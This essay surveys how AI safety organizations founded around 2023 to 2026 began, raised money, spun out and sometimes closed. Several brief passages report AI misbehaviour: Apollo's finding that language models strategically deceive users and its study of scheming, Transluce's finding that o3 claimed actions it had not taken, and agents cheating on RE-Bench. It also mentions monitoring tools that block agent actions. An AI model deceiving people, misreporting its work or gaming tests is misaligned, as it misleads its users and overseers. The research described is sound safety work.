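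LawZero launched with more than 15 researchers and $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organizations, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). LawZero says a later grant brought the total to over $35 million.

In September 2026, LawZero announced C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, several times the total it had raised before. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that LawZero would use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

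LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", but most of its funding now comes from two governments, and Canada's AI minister described the investment as strengthening the country's own AI capacity. The nonprofit form still gives LawZero some protection, because neither government owns shares that would let it choose the board. But either government could decline to renew its grant, and few other donors could replace a sum this large.

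### What the two sides have to agree

Both sides need a written agreement before the team leaves. The table lists the main subjects it should cover, with examples from the spin-outs above and from Apollo Research and Luthien, two safety organizations that converted from nonprofit to company and had to answer many of the same questions as a spin-out. The details about Apollo come from Luthien, which studied Apollo's approach before choosing its own.

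| Subject | Question to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and other intellectual property | Who owns it, and what is it worth? | Apollo hired an outside firm to value it and paid the nonprofit that amount |
| Name | Can the team keep using the parent's? | ARC Evals became METR |
| Staff | Who moves, and on what contract? | Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit |
| Board | Who can vote on the deal, and can anyone serve on both boards? | Ought's directors had no interests in Elicit |
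| Leftover grants | Can the team take them? | Luthien consulted each of its donors |
| Mission | Who protects it after the parent lets go? | Apollo reserved two board seats for independent directors |

Intellectual property causes the most difficulty when a nonprofit's team becomes a company, because the nonprofit must not give charitable assets away to private owners. Suppose an independent valuer values a nonprofit's software at $2 million, and investors value the new company at $20 million, including the software and the money they put in. The nonprofit could take 10% of the shares in exchange for the software. It would then receive $10 million if the company later sold for $100 million, assuming no new shares were issued in the meantime, and nothing if the company failed.

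The nonprofit could instead ask for $2 million in cash, which is safer for the nonprofit but might use up much of the company's first investment. Either way, a low valuation benefits the company at the nonprofit's expense. The people who understand the software best are usually about to join the company, so they shouldn't set the price. Ought's board used an independent valuation and took advice from nonprofit lawyers. Luthien's founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company, so no sale was needed.

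Leftover grant money is easier to transfer when the parent and the spin-out are both charities, since the parent can usually pass it on for the same purpose. A donor who paid for open research may not want what is left to go to a company with investors, so Luthien's approach of asking each donor makes sense.

Directors who sit on both organizations' boards can help the new one at first because they know its history. But they have a conflict of interest whenever the two organizations compete for a grant or disagree about the separation. It is safer if they don't vote on those matters and the separation agreement sets a date when they will leave one of the boards.

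### Mechanize and the people who left Epoch AI

In 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces and other training material for AI systems. Its stated aim was to make it possible to automate the whole economy. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize was announced, and that the other two planned to stay for about another month.

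Besiroglu resigned from Epoch and then started a new company, so Epoch's board did not have to approve a separation. But much of Epoch's money came from donors who wanted to reduce the risks of AI, and critics thought the new company would increase those risks. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

Some critics also saw a misuse of donations. Epoch had paid the founders to study AI progress, which gave them knowledge and a reputation useful for building an AI company. One online commenter went further, suggesting they had developed the startup idea with money from Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder. When asked for evidence, the commenter conceded that it would be too strong to say the founders had definitely built Mechanize while at Epoch.

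In November, the founders answered their safety critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or central text they could respond to. The complaint is fair, because the debate is spread over hundreds of essays, but it doesn't address the worry about donations, which would remain even if the founders were right about the risks.

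The best defence on that point is that donors paid for research and Epoch published it. A grant doesn't commit researchers to particular work for the rest of their careers, and a nonprofit that demanded such a commitment would lose good applicants. Epoch also kept its main funder after the affair, as Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch in October 2026.

The critics have a stronger case about what happens before people leave. Someone planning a company has a personal interest in which questions the nonprofit studies and what data it collects. Nonprofits can require staff to disclose such plans, move departing staff off closely related projects during their notice period, and keep unpublished data in-house. Mechanize also fits the Lightcone commenter's warning that more people from the field would start selling training tasks to AI companies.

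### How spin-outs compare with new organizations

A spin-out starts with a team that has already worked through disagreements, missed deadlines and at least one round of hiring, so its leaders know who does good work. Funders can read the team's publications and ask the parent institution about it, which takes less time than evaluating an unfamiliar team from its plan. The parent has also paid for the team's early period, when it was least likely to produce anything useful.

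Administration is harder for a spin-out because it has to work for a full staff from the start. Two founders can learn to run a payroll with only themselves to pay, but LawZero had more than 15 researchers at launch, and a payroll mistake would have affected all of them.

An evaluations group also has to protect the confidential information that companies give it. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A large parent organization might have had a security team to share, but ARC, METR's former parent, was probably too small to offer one.

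A spin-out can cost the parent institution money as well as staff. Suppose two teams split administrative costs of $300,000 a year equally. If one leaves, the other may still need $200,000 worth of administration, because one accountant and one set of insurance policies can serve either one team or two. The remaining team would then pay $50,000 a year more than before, even though it is doing nothing new.

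ARC kept a clear purpose after its evaluators left. It had five full-time researchers in January 2026, and Christiano returned as executive director later that year to lead its theoretical work. Mila's founder stopped leading it, but the institute was large and he continued to advise it. Ought had little left besides its shares in Elicit. Before agreeing to a spin-out, a board should therefore consider what the remaining staff will do and whether donors will still fund their work.

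### Whether the route or the selection explains their success

METR and LawZero, both spin-outs, have raised far more than most new safety organizations. Their success may exaggerate the advantages of spinning out, because institutions run many projects that never leave, and outsiders rarely hear about the ones that fail. Failures are easier to see among groups that start independently, since these groups usually have a name and a website.

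Suppose 20 equally good teams begin work, ten inside institutions and ten independently. In each group, four teams produce good results within two years, and three of those four are still doing well two years later. The institutions spin out only their four teams with good results and move the other six to other projects.

| | Started alone | Started inside an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that began | 10 | 10 |
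| Teams that outsiders see as organizations | 10 | 4 |
| Doing well after four years | 3 | 3 |
| Apparent success rate | 30% | 75% |

The spin-outs seem to succeed two and a half times as often as independent groups, although starting inside an institution made no difference. A fair comparison would either count every team from the day it began or compare spin-outs with independent groups that had already worked for two years and had similar results. Nobody has done either for AI safety.

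The individual cases don't settle whether having a parent institution helps. Bengio is one of the best-known AI researchers in the world and could probably have raised $30 million without an incubation period at Mila. Elicit attracted investors with a popular product. METR is better evidence that a parent can help, since it used its time at ARC to develop the ideas and relationships its later work depended on. But Timaeus had no parent and still received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant after its merger.

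If institutions quietly close their weak projects, a funder can expect a spin-out to do better than an average new group, even if this selection is the only reason. A researcher deciding where to start faces different odds, because their team at an institution may never spin out. But they risk less there, since they will usually still have a job if their project fails.

### When a team should leave

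The clearest reason to leave is that the parent's legal form keeps the team from raising money it needs. Elicit was in this situation because its parent, Ought, could not sell shares.

A team also has good reason to spin out when it and its parent need different things from the same managers, as ARC and its evaluators did. This problem gets worse as the team grows, because each hire for one agenda takes up supervision or money the other could have used. A team that only wants faster decisions can first ask for its own budget and the authority to hire. If the parent agrees, the team gets much of the benefit of independence without having to recruit a board.

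Bengio's wish to put safety before commercial goals explains why he didn't start a company, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave Mila, which was already a nonprofit. A separate organization let him concentrate on one agenda and raise money for it alone, which would have been harder at an institute with many research groups.

A team should usually stay if its work depends on something it can't take along, such as unreleased models, a large computing cluster or a supply of doctoral students. Staying is also wiser if the team has only one senior researcher and relies on the parent institution's other staff to fill the other roles, since the new organization would need to hire for those roles most urgently.

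Teams can test whether they are ready to separate by asking two funders to commit in writing to supporting them if they do. If both agree to cover the first year, the team can negotiate with its parent knowing what it can afford. If neither does, its members still have their jobs and have learned that their fundraising relied more on the parent's name than they thought.

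## How organizations founded from 2023 to 2025 began

METR, Elicit and LawZero started with staff and work from another institution. Most other founders in those years started with less. The table below lists 12 organizations that began between 2023 and 2025. Most entries come from the organizations' announcements or their funders. Goodfire's legal form comes from a weaker source, the startup database entry FounderLodge's *Goodfire* (2024). Entries marked "unknown" or "unconfirmed" still need checking.

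| Organization | Year | Founders' previous work | Route | First known money | Legal form | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 2023 | AI safety research, often together | New team with a fiscal sponsor | $1.5 million grant | Sponsored project, then public benefit corporation | Running, nearly 40 staff |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Early-career research | New team with a fiscal sponsor | $142,000 grant | Sponsored project at first | Merged into Resolution |
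| METR | 2023 | Evaluations at ARC | Spin-out | Unknown | Nonprofit | Running, over 30 staff |
| Elicit | 2023 | Research tools at Ought | Spin-out | $9 million investment | Public benefit corporation | Unconfirmed |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Government and AI policy | Set up by the government | Unknown | Government body | Running |
| Transluce | 2024 | University research | New nonprofit | Unknown | Nonprofit | Unconfirmed, but active in late 2025 |
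| Goodfire | 2024 | A startup and Google DeepMind | New company | $7 million investment | Public benefit corporation | Running |
| Luthien | 2024–25 | MATS fellowship | Catalyze's pilot | Nearly $190,000 | Nonprofit, then public benefit corporation | Running |
| Wiser Human | 2024–25 | Unknown | Catalyze's pilot | $15,000 | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
| TamperSec | 2024–25 | Unknown | Catalyze's pilot | Unknown | Company | Unconfirmed |
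| Coordinal Research | 2025 | MATS fellowships | Two projects from Catalyze's pilot joined | At least $110,000 | Unknown | Winding down by May |
| LawZero | 2025 | Leading Mila | Spin-out | $30 million in donations | Nonprofit | Running |

### Apollo Research: an agenda and a team

When Apollo Research announced itself in May 2023, it had an agenda, a fiscal sponsor and some starter funding. It had not chosen a legal form, and expected to leave its sponsor within 6 to 12 months. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher with a regranting budget, wrote on Apollo's funding page that his ideal agenda for a new organization would be close to Apollo's.

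Apollo produced its first prominent result about five months later, when it showed for the British government's AI Safety Summit that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, hired Apollo to build tests for deception, and OpenAI let the team look for weaknesses in a service for customizing its models before releasing it. The interpretability researchers published three papers. In one, they tested a new method for finding the parts of a network that matter to its computation and got mostly negative results.

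The team grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Apollo Research (2024) also listed what had gone wrong in its first year:

- The team kept its interpretability work private for six months because it feared that others would use it to make AI more capable. Going without outside feedback cost more than expected, although the founders weren't sure the decision was wrong given what they knew.
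- Some projects were too broad. The team tried to develop the new interpretability framework and its method in about nine months, and moved to large models before the method clearly worked on small ones. Another project was meant to show, from beginning to end, how training could make a model deceptive. The team later cut it down to one small part of the question.
- For nine months, Apollo consulted experts only informally. The founders wished they had appointed official advisers earlier, because a clear role produces more detailed feedback.
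- Fundraising took much of the leaders' time, even though Open Philanthropy had made its $1.5 million grant within weeks of the launch. Some candidates went to industry because Apollo couldn't make firm offers quickly enough or match their pay expectations.

Apollo's admissions of mistakes are better evidence than most founders' testimony, because Apollo had little to gain from making them in a document that also asked for donations. The lesson about secrecy is the hardest for other organizations to apply, because a team that publishes early may never learn whether it gave AI companies a useful idea.

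By December 2024, Apollo Research had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release, according to its *18-month update* (2024). Apollo left its sponsor in January 2026, almost 32 months after launch, and became a public benefit corporation. In 2023, its founders had said they would ideally rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, because selling audits could give them bad incentives. They said they would consider becoming a company if donations were scarce and they had a product that made AI safer.

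Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change mainly because demand for its work was growing and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It raised seed funding from investors led by Fifty Years, the firm behind the 5050 programme. Its first product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions.

The founders' original worry still applies, because Apollo wants to sell monitoring to companies at the frontier of AI agents while also evaluating frontier models. One of its three board seats belongs to an independent "mission director" who may put the mission before other considerations. The director can object but cannot outvote the other two members.

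Apollo Research has also changed its research priorities. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks testing current models second, behind studying how models come to scheme, or covertly pursue unintended goals. Apollo Research made the change because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. It still runs evaluations, and in November 2026 it described a four-month pilot in which six evaluators worked with OpenAI across training, testing and the company's internal use of its models.

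### Timaeus: an unusual theory and a small grant

Timaeus began with four people and $142,000 from regrantors, including Hubinger and Ryan Kidd. This was about a tenth the size of Apollo's first large grant. Ashgro was the fiscal sponsor. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, had established the research agenda, and two papers were already largely complete.

Timaeus's research agenda depended partly on phase transitions, points in training at which a network's internal structure changes form. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, a reader asked whether anyone had shown that these occur in realistic networks. The team replied that nobody had yet shown this in the sense its theory required, but that it was reasonably confident they existed.

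Within four months, Timaeus had found hidden changes in a small language model, but they were not necessarily sudden when measured in training steps, so the team began calling them "developmental stages". It also said it expected enough of a network's structure to form in such stages for the approach to be useful, but not all of it. Revising the claim to fit the data was reasonable, but it also made the claim easier to satisfy.

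By early 2025, Timaeus had eight people and around $2.5 million for the year, about 17 times its initial budget. It had applied its methods to models with billions of parameters, and a leading machine learning conference had highlighted one of its papers. It was also starting two projects with the UK institute (Timaeus, 2025). One was to examine whether a model's good test score reflected real ability or memorized answers. The other was to study how far a thief could compress a model, since a smaller file is easier to smuggle out. The founders said they could not apply their research directly to safety earlier because they first had to check the science and make it work on larger models.

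They did not publish a list of regrets like Apollo's, but their next step suggests that they saw limits to what a small organization could do. In June 2026, they helped found Sequent. Its founders renamed it Resolution two weeks later, after discovering that a friend's startup already had the name, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Resolution's founders argued that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. They thought the necessary engineering would be hard for small groups, and that a large group could spread the cost of security and computing across several research areas.

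Resolution gives its research directors substantial control over hiring and the direction of their own areas, to keep the advantages of small teams. But the founders admit that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer people to start other organizations. They also don't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, so another group of junior researchers with an unusual theory may have to look elsewhere. Timaeus, by contrast, recruited research assistants around the time of its launch.

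### Transluce: academics with working tools

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. Steinhardt was a professor at Berkeley who had worked at OpenAI, and Schwettmann was a research scientist at MIT who had already founded two nonprofits. They wanted to build tools for understanding AI systems and let anyone inspect those tools, because they thought companies had a conflict of interest when judging their own models.

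Transluce released three demonstrations of such tools on its first day, each using AI to find patterns in another model's behaviour or internal activity. One user later tried the internal-activity tool on a Llama model that answered that the word "berry" contained no letter R. The tool grouped some of the active neurons under currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" can mean rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model answered correctly. This was one user's experiment on an easy question, but the tool let the user find and test a possible cause of the error that was not visible in the model's answers.

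About a year after launch, Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* listed much more work. The team had tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model repeatedly claimed to have taken actions it had not. Transluce had also trained AI "investigators" to search for rare, harmful responses, which showed that some openly available models could recommend self-harm. More than 25 organizations, including Anthropic and METR, had used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing records of what AI agents do.

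Use by other organizations is a better sign than downloads, but the figures come from a fundraising page and don't show how much the tool changed anyone's decisions. Transluce was then seeking $11 million for the year, including $2 million through Manifund. About 20% of its funding already came from paid work. It planned to spend 60% of new donations on expanding existing research and 5% on overheads.

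The founders did not say publicly what they would do differently, but they described how they might fail, mostly by being "moderately successful but not doing enough to move the needle". For example, people could use the tools without understanding AI much better, or AI could advance faster than the tools. An organization in that position would keep attracting users and donors, so its founders need some other way to notice that it is falling short.

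### Goodfire: interpretability with venture capital

Goodfire also started with experienced people, but it chose to raise money from investors. According to Contrary Research, Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company in June 2024. Ho had started the recruiting company RippleMatch. McGrath had founded DeepMind's interpretability team and was one of the three official advisers Apollo wished it had appointed sooner.

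Goodfire announced $7 million in seed funding two months after its founding. At that stage it could offer investors a team with both kinds of experience and a plan to build tools that would let developers understand and edit models.

In its first year, Goodfire developed a platform called Ember for this purpose and worked on it with customers. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* also reported a much larger investment of $50 million. In February 2026, the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, up from $200 million in April 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The three rounds total $207 million.

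Goodfire's funding announcements do not mention early mistakes, which is normal for documents that investors and customers will read. They are also weak evidence about safety. A tool that shows why a model deceives people could help the model's developers fix the deception, but a customer could use the same tool to make a model more capable, and investors can profit from either use.

### Safe Superintelligence and the other neolabs

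Some new research companies, which journalists call neolabs, are even harder to classify. Well-known AI researchers start them after leaving large technology firms. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that *The Economist* counted 29 that had raised a combined $23 billion over two years, or almost $800 million each on average. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published code.

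Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within four months and has now raised $8 billion in total. It describes a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product, and intends to advance AI's abilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

The first reason to count it as a safety organization is this goal. If the safest design for a superintelligence differs greatly from today's models, someone may have to build it to find out whether it works. A company with patient investors and no other product also has less reason to rush an unsafe model to market. The table above includes Goodfire and Elicit, which are also companies, so excluding it just for being a company would be inconsistent.

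The case against is that, even if its founders are sincere, a company trying to build superintelligence adds to the danger that safety researchers want to reduce. Its success could also pressure competitors to move faster. Outsiders can't test a promise to keep safety ahead the way they can check Apollo's papers or use Transluce's tools.

Those who object to calling Safe Superintelligence a safety organization have the better argument if the term means an organization that mainly studies harm from AI and how to prevent it. By that definition, the company belongs with Anthropic and OpenAI, which also do safety research while building more capable systems. If it published safety results, or delayed a more capable model because of such results, that would be a good reason to reconsider.

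The other neolabs vary widely. Former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion and sells a platform for customizing models. Its stated aim is to extend human will and judgement, which is different from preventing catastrophe. Including all 29 companies would make safety research look like one of the best-funded fields in science. Safe Superintelligence alone has raised 50 times Resolution's $160 million grant.

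### Two beginnings in 2026

Experienced researchers who want to start a nonprofit can now raise far more than Apollo or Timaeus could. Rishub Jain worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, before joining the company's AI safety team in 2023. A year later, he and colleagues found that people and AI together identified problems in models somewhat better than AI alone. The modest gain discouraged some of the team but not Jain, who left and continued the work in his spare time, partly at his own expense.

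Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and started Sampura Research, which another former Google employee, Joshua Jacob, planned to join. They had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to NDTV Profit. Jain had first asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant for research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to return with a more ambitious proposal. Coefficient then funded the work for 18 months.

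Sampura plans to build a "judge" that combines AI with human reviewers. For example, the AI might ask a person for help when it is unsure. A public leaderboard would compare this combined judge with judges that use only AI or only people. Jain and Jacob accept that AI alone may be best. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that such general benchmarks are useful. She compares them to declaring a medicine safe without specifying the illness, dose or patient. Sampura could partly answer her by reporting results separately for different uses. It would also have to show that people still help as the models improve, since the original advantage was small.

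Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. Vaikuntanathan is a cryptographer, and Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start RESI.

RESI wants to apply the approach of modern cryptography, its founders' field, to AI safety. Early codes went through cycles of attack and repair. Modern cryptographers instead defined precisely what "secure" meant, designed methods that met the definition under stated assumptions, and proved that some goals were impossible. RESI hopes to find similar definitions of AI safety and to study whether guarantees for separate components still hold when those components form a larger system.

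This history is encouraging, but security was easier for cryptographers to define. They could call a system secure if an attacker couldn't learn a secret or forge a message. A precise definition of harmless behaviour may still leave out important harms. RESI's founders reply that security also once seemed vague, and that even partial definitions and impossibility results could guide people who build current systems.

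RESI has a general method and possible research topics, but it had not chosen its working groups or their leaders when it introduced itself. Apollo, by contrast, launched with specific experiments in mind. The reputations of RESI's founders probably allow them to recruit people before choosing topics, which unknown researchers would struggle to do. The size of RESI's initial funding is unknown.

Large grants have become much faster, as Resolution's example shows. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Of the total, $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The base alone is about 760 times Timaeus's first grant. Resolution's founders were unusually well known to funders, so the grant's size and speed are not a guide to what a first-time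 applicant can expect.

### What the table supports

Funding amounts are known for eight of the 12 organizations, and the earliest known amounts range from $15,000 to $30 million. The three largest went to Elicit, Goodfire and LawZero, whose founders had already led a company, a research team or an institute. The other five were about $1.5 million or less. This fits the idea that funders give more to experienced founders, but Elicit and Goodfire could also sell shares, so LawZero is the only one of the three that shows how much donors will give.

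The UK institute differed in having government backing from the start. Its department employed one AI researcher in June 2023. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). By comparison, Apollo took eight months to add eight people, and Timaeus had only eight after more than a year.

**Time to a first result.** Apollo produced its first result about five months after announcing itself. Transluce had tools to show on its first day, Timaeus had papers that were nearly finished, and METR and Elicit brought published work or a product from their parent organizations. These times depend heavily on when founders announce themselves. A team that works quietly for a year and then launches with a paper appears to have produced it immediately. Measuring from when the founders began the work would be fairer, but most announcements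 don't include that date.

Six of the 12 organizations were clearly still operating as separate organizations in 2026. Timaeus had merged into Resolution, Coordinal was winding down, and the status of the other four is unconfirmed, so between 50% and 83% were still running. Including the six other projects from Catalyze's pilot, whose status is also unknown, would widen the range to between 33% and 89%, which is too wide to show whether these organizations usually last.

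Closed organizations disappear from such lists because directories remove them, their websites expire, and their founders' profiles show only their next jobs. Some teams never announce themselves, so they are never listed. Coordinal is in the table as a closure partly because Ronak Mehta wrote about winding it down, which few founders do.

Mergers and new names cause similar problems. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes another small group joining Resolution, despite some worries that research automation there might make AI more capable. Someone who searches for these teams in a few years may wrongly conclude that they failed, and a search for Sequent will find a different company. Funders could prevent much of this confusion by publishing what happened to every organization they gave initial funding, including those that closed.

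## Early mistakes when money is short

Founders rarely explain in public why their organization closed. Ronak Mehta did so in May 2026, while winding down Coordinal Research, and he was unusually specific about money, dates and the reasons funders gave for saying no. He deliberately said little about why his partnerships ended.

Accounts from three other small groups help show which of Mehta's problems were common. Luthien and Wiser Human took part in the same Catalyze pilot as he did. The third, AISafety.com, was a startup that stopped trading in April 2023 after 18 months (Elverlin, *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup*, 2023).

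### What happened at Coordinal

Mehta has a doctorate in machine learning and had worked at an AI startup for a year. After taking part in MATS in 2024, he quit his engineering job and joined Catalyze's programme. For his application, he scored possible projects against several criteria. This led him to software that automates safety research, an idea he thought others were neglecting.

A researcher would type a request into Coordinal's platform, such as repeating a published experiment with one change. The platform would set up a computer in the cloud, and AI agents would gather background material, write the code and run the experiment. The researcher would get a report and a record of what the agents had done. Mehta expected AI to speed up research whatever he did, and he wanted safety researchers to benefit sooner.

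He tried working with one co-founder during the programme, but they split up in late January 2025. He then teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, another participant, who had a similar idea. They spent much of the next few months on grant applications, all of which failed.

In April, someone at a shared office put Mehta back in touch with a funder who had turned down both founders' pitches at Catalyze. He spent about three hours writing the funder one email, and it worked. Mehta's Manifund record shows five gifts totalling $40,062, followed about three months later by one of $85,000. The donors had given to a planned nonprofit, but the founders set up an ordinary company and turned the full $125,000 into a SAFE. If the company is ever sold, Manifund will return the donors' share of the proceeds to their charitable accounts.

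Mehta and Thibodeau joined the 5050 accelerator that September and split up in October. Mehta started working with a new co-founder in November, and they parted in late January 2026.

He then made a last push on his own, improving his system's score on a research benchmark and trying to finish an app that anyone could use. In mid-February, he showed the app to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta was burned out by then and decided to continue only if he got funding. He sent Coefficient Giving a one-year budget of $1 million to cover three engineers or researchers, contractors equal to about two more, a half-time chief operating officer and $250,000 of computing. Coefficient declined in April because it thought he had too little research experience. The company still exists but is dormant.

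### Why AI companies overtook the product

Part of Coordinal's platform was a scaffold, the software around an AI model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. At first, Mehta thought his scaffold was at least as good as anything he could get elsewhere. Then Anthropic released and improved Claude Code, its agent for writing and running code. Anthropic also gave Claude Code a feature much like Mehta's tool for managing several agents at once, and AI companies added oversight tools similar to his.

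AI companies have a strong reason to build such tools, because a model is worth more to customers if it can finish a task without help. They also have far more engineers than a two-person startup and can adapt the model and the tools to each other.

Luthien had the same problem. In *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*, its founder, Dhyani, describes building software that sat between an AI model and its users and could block or change what passed between them. AI companies then put similar safeguards into their own products. Anthropic also restricted how subscribers could use its models through outside software, so Luthien could not promise its users that Anthropic wouldn't suspend their accounts. Dhyani stepped down in mid-2026, and his co-founder, Scott Wofford, took over the software.

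AISafety.com's plan became obsolete mainly on the research side. The startup planned to automate office tasks for businesses using OpenAI's GPT-3 model. In return, it would get data on tasks where the model followed standard procedure when a sensible person would have departed from it. Elverlin hoped this would reveal a lasting weakness in how language models reason about strategy, but experiments with GPT-4 suggested that the failures came from GPT-3's limited capability. Microsoft was also about to add language models to Office, which threatened the business.

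Dhyani considers this one of the best ways to fail, because he wanted AI companies to use such safeguards and now they do. Coordinal doesn't have that consolation, because Mehta wanted safety researchers to gain more from automation than people who make AI more capable, and Claude Code is available to both.

None of the founders could have predicted a particular product launch, but they could have considered the risk that an AI company might build the same thing. In its spring 2025 funding pitch, Coordinal Research listed four likely causes of failure: models that were too weak, expensive computing, sceptical researchers, and the danger of helping to make AI more capable. Neither the pitch nor Dhyani's list of risks for Luthien mentioned competition from an AI company.

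### Whether a small grant can do harm

Mehta thinks a grant too small for the work may be worse than none, because it gives founders enough to keep trying but not enough to succeed. Coordinal needed more than half of its $125,000 for computing and contractors. The rest, split between two founders over six months, would come to at most about $5,200 a month each, which is very little in the San Francisco Bay Area.

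The best argument for his view concerns what founders would otherwise do. Coordinal received its first gifts about a year before Coefficient turned it down. Without those gifts, Mehta might have taken a job at an established organization much earlier. The donors spent $125,000, and the field may also have lost a year of a capable engineer's work.

AISafety.com's experience supports Mehta's argument. The organization had $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $55,000 of Elverlin's own money, which lasted 18 months only because Elverlin took no salary and paid his colleagues modestly. A commenter on Elverlin's post argues, much as Mehta does, that startups need a certain minimum size and that small attempts are inefficient.

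However, Mehta's best result cost only about $30,000 in computing, roughly a quarter of what Coordinal had raised. He says he was too frugal early on and should have paid for these experiments six to ten months sooner. Coordinal's funding was too small to build a platform and pay two salaries, but it was enough to produce a result that other people could judge.

Wiser Human spent an entire grant on computing, mostly for 60,000 tests of how AI agents behave when a task conflicts with a rule. The tests led to a finished paper on giving agents an approved way to raise such conflicts with people. None of the grant went to salaries, so the founders must have lived on other money or worked unpaid, and the paper cost more to produce than the grant covered.

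More money would not have solved all of Luthien's problems. Dhyani raised about $200,000 for Luthien, including a $150,000 seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. His published expenses total about $164,000, 87% of it for pay and related costs. He released working software but concluded that it had few good uses.

Mehta's claim therefore seems right for grants that keep a team running but don't fund any project it can finish. A donor with $40,000 could avoid making such a grant by paying for one experiment with an end date instead of part of a much larger plan.

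### Feedback that came too late

Mehta says he built the platform for himself and rarely thought it was ready to show anyone. When he showed it at a conference in early 2025, people were interested but not amazed. A funder who saw a demonstration told him to make the interface much better, so he began building a web app and the cloud computing it required, but a year later his friend still couldn't use it.

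So his early feedback came from the wrong people. Funders and conference visitors could say whether a demonstration impressed them, but only a safety researcher with an experiment to run could have told him whether the platform saved time. Coordinal promised in its pitch that researchers would be testing within three months, and estimated that a reasonably sized project cost about $100, not counting specialized chips. At that price, the founders could have spent $10,000 to run 100 projects for other researchers and asked them which results were useful.

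Mehta's benchmark results also came late. RE-Bench, made by METR, consists of seven machine learning research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code an agent starts with, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution. Over a month in early 2026, he raised his system's average from 0.547 to 1.624 using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. He says six of the seven tasks reliably gave results free of technical faults and cheating by the agents.

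These figures are self-reported and exclude outliers. The system scored well above the reference solution on only three of the seven tasks. If it scored about 1 on the other four, it must have averaged nearly 2.5 on those three, so they account for most of the high average. Mehta also adjusted the system repeatedly while testing it on the same tasks, in about 17 full runs and 77 shorter ones. Some of the gain came from fixing faults in his own software, and the system might do worse on unfamiliar research.

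He sent the results to METR but got no clear follow-up and didn't press for one. By his account, newer models have since matched or beaten them. The results might have helped far more in the spring of 2025, when he and Thibodeau were applying for grants. The Catalyze cohort had also included an expert, Dhyani, who co-wrote the RE-Bench paper.

Other founders' experience suggests that early feedback isn't always enough. Dhyani publicly asked for testers several months before he left. Safety teams at AI companies told him that his approach seemed important, but he spent most of his workday fixing compatibility problems that the approach had caused. Elverlin's first customer paid $1,300 a month and was very satisfied, but the project produced none of the data he wanted for research. When he presented the full product, the people who would use it were enthusiastic, but the customer's purchasing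 lead put off a decision for a month, and its automation department was already building a rival product.

A commenter suggested that Elverlin could have done the office tasks by hand to see whether anyone would pay before he built the software. Elverlin agreed that this might have worked, and that he could have failed faster. Doing the tasks by hand would have tested the business but not the research, since he could not have learned anything about GPT-3 from data on a person's work.

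### Three jobs and three co-founders

Mehta tried to run the organization, do the research engineering and build the cloud systems, often alone and while raising money. By the end, he had about 350,000 lines of code but no product he could share. He had also led workshops for MATS and started on a separate product for overseeing AI agents, and he now considers both distractions.

He ignored his doubts about his partners, and he believes he should have ended both of his later partnerships sooner or started alone. He thinks the standard advice to find a co-founder partly serves funders and investors, who want protection in case one founder leaves.

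It is hard to know how much other founders should trust such doubts. People tend to remember doubts that proved right, and a founder who worked through early doubts and stayed with a partner for years would have little reason to write about them. Research on ordinary startups is also mixed on whether founders need a partner.

The splits were friendly, but Coordinal still had to spend time and money on them. Mehta and Thibodeau each owned half of the company, so they had to unwind it carefully. The second split required an agreement on who owned the work and what pay was fair.

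His two lessons are also in tension, because a founder who starts alone has even more jobs to do. As one solution, Mehta suggests working on independent funding with a loose link to an existing group instead of founding an organization. That would have removed much of the administration, but not the engineering.

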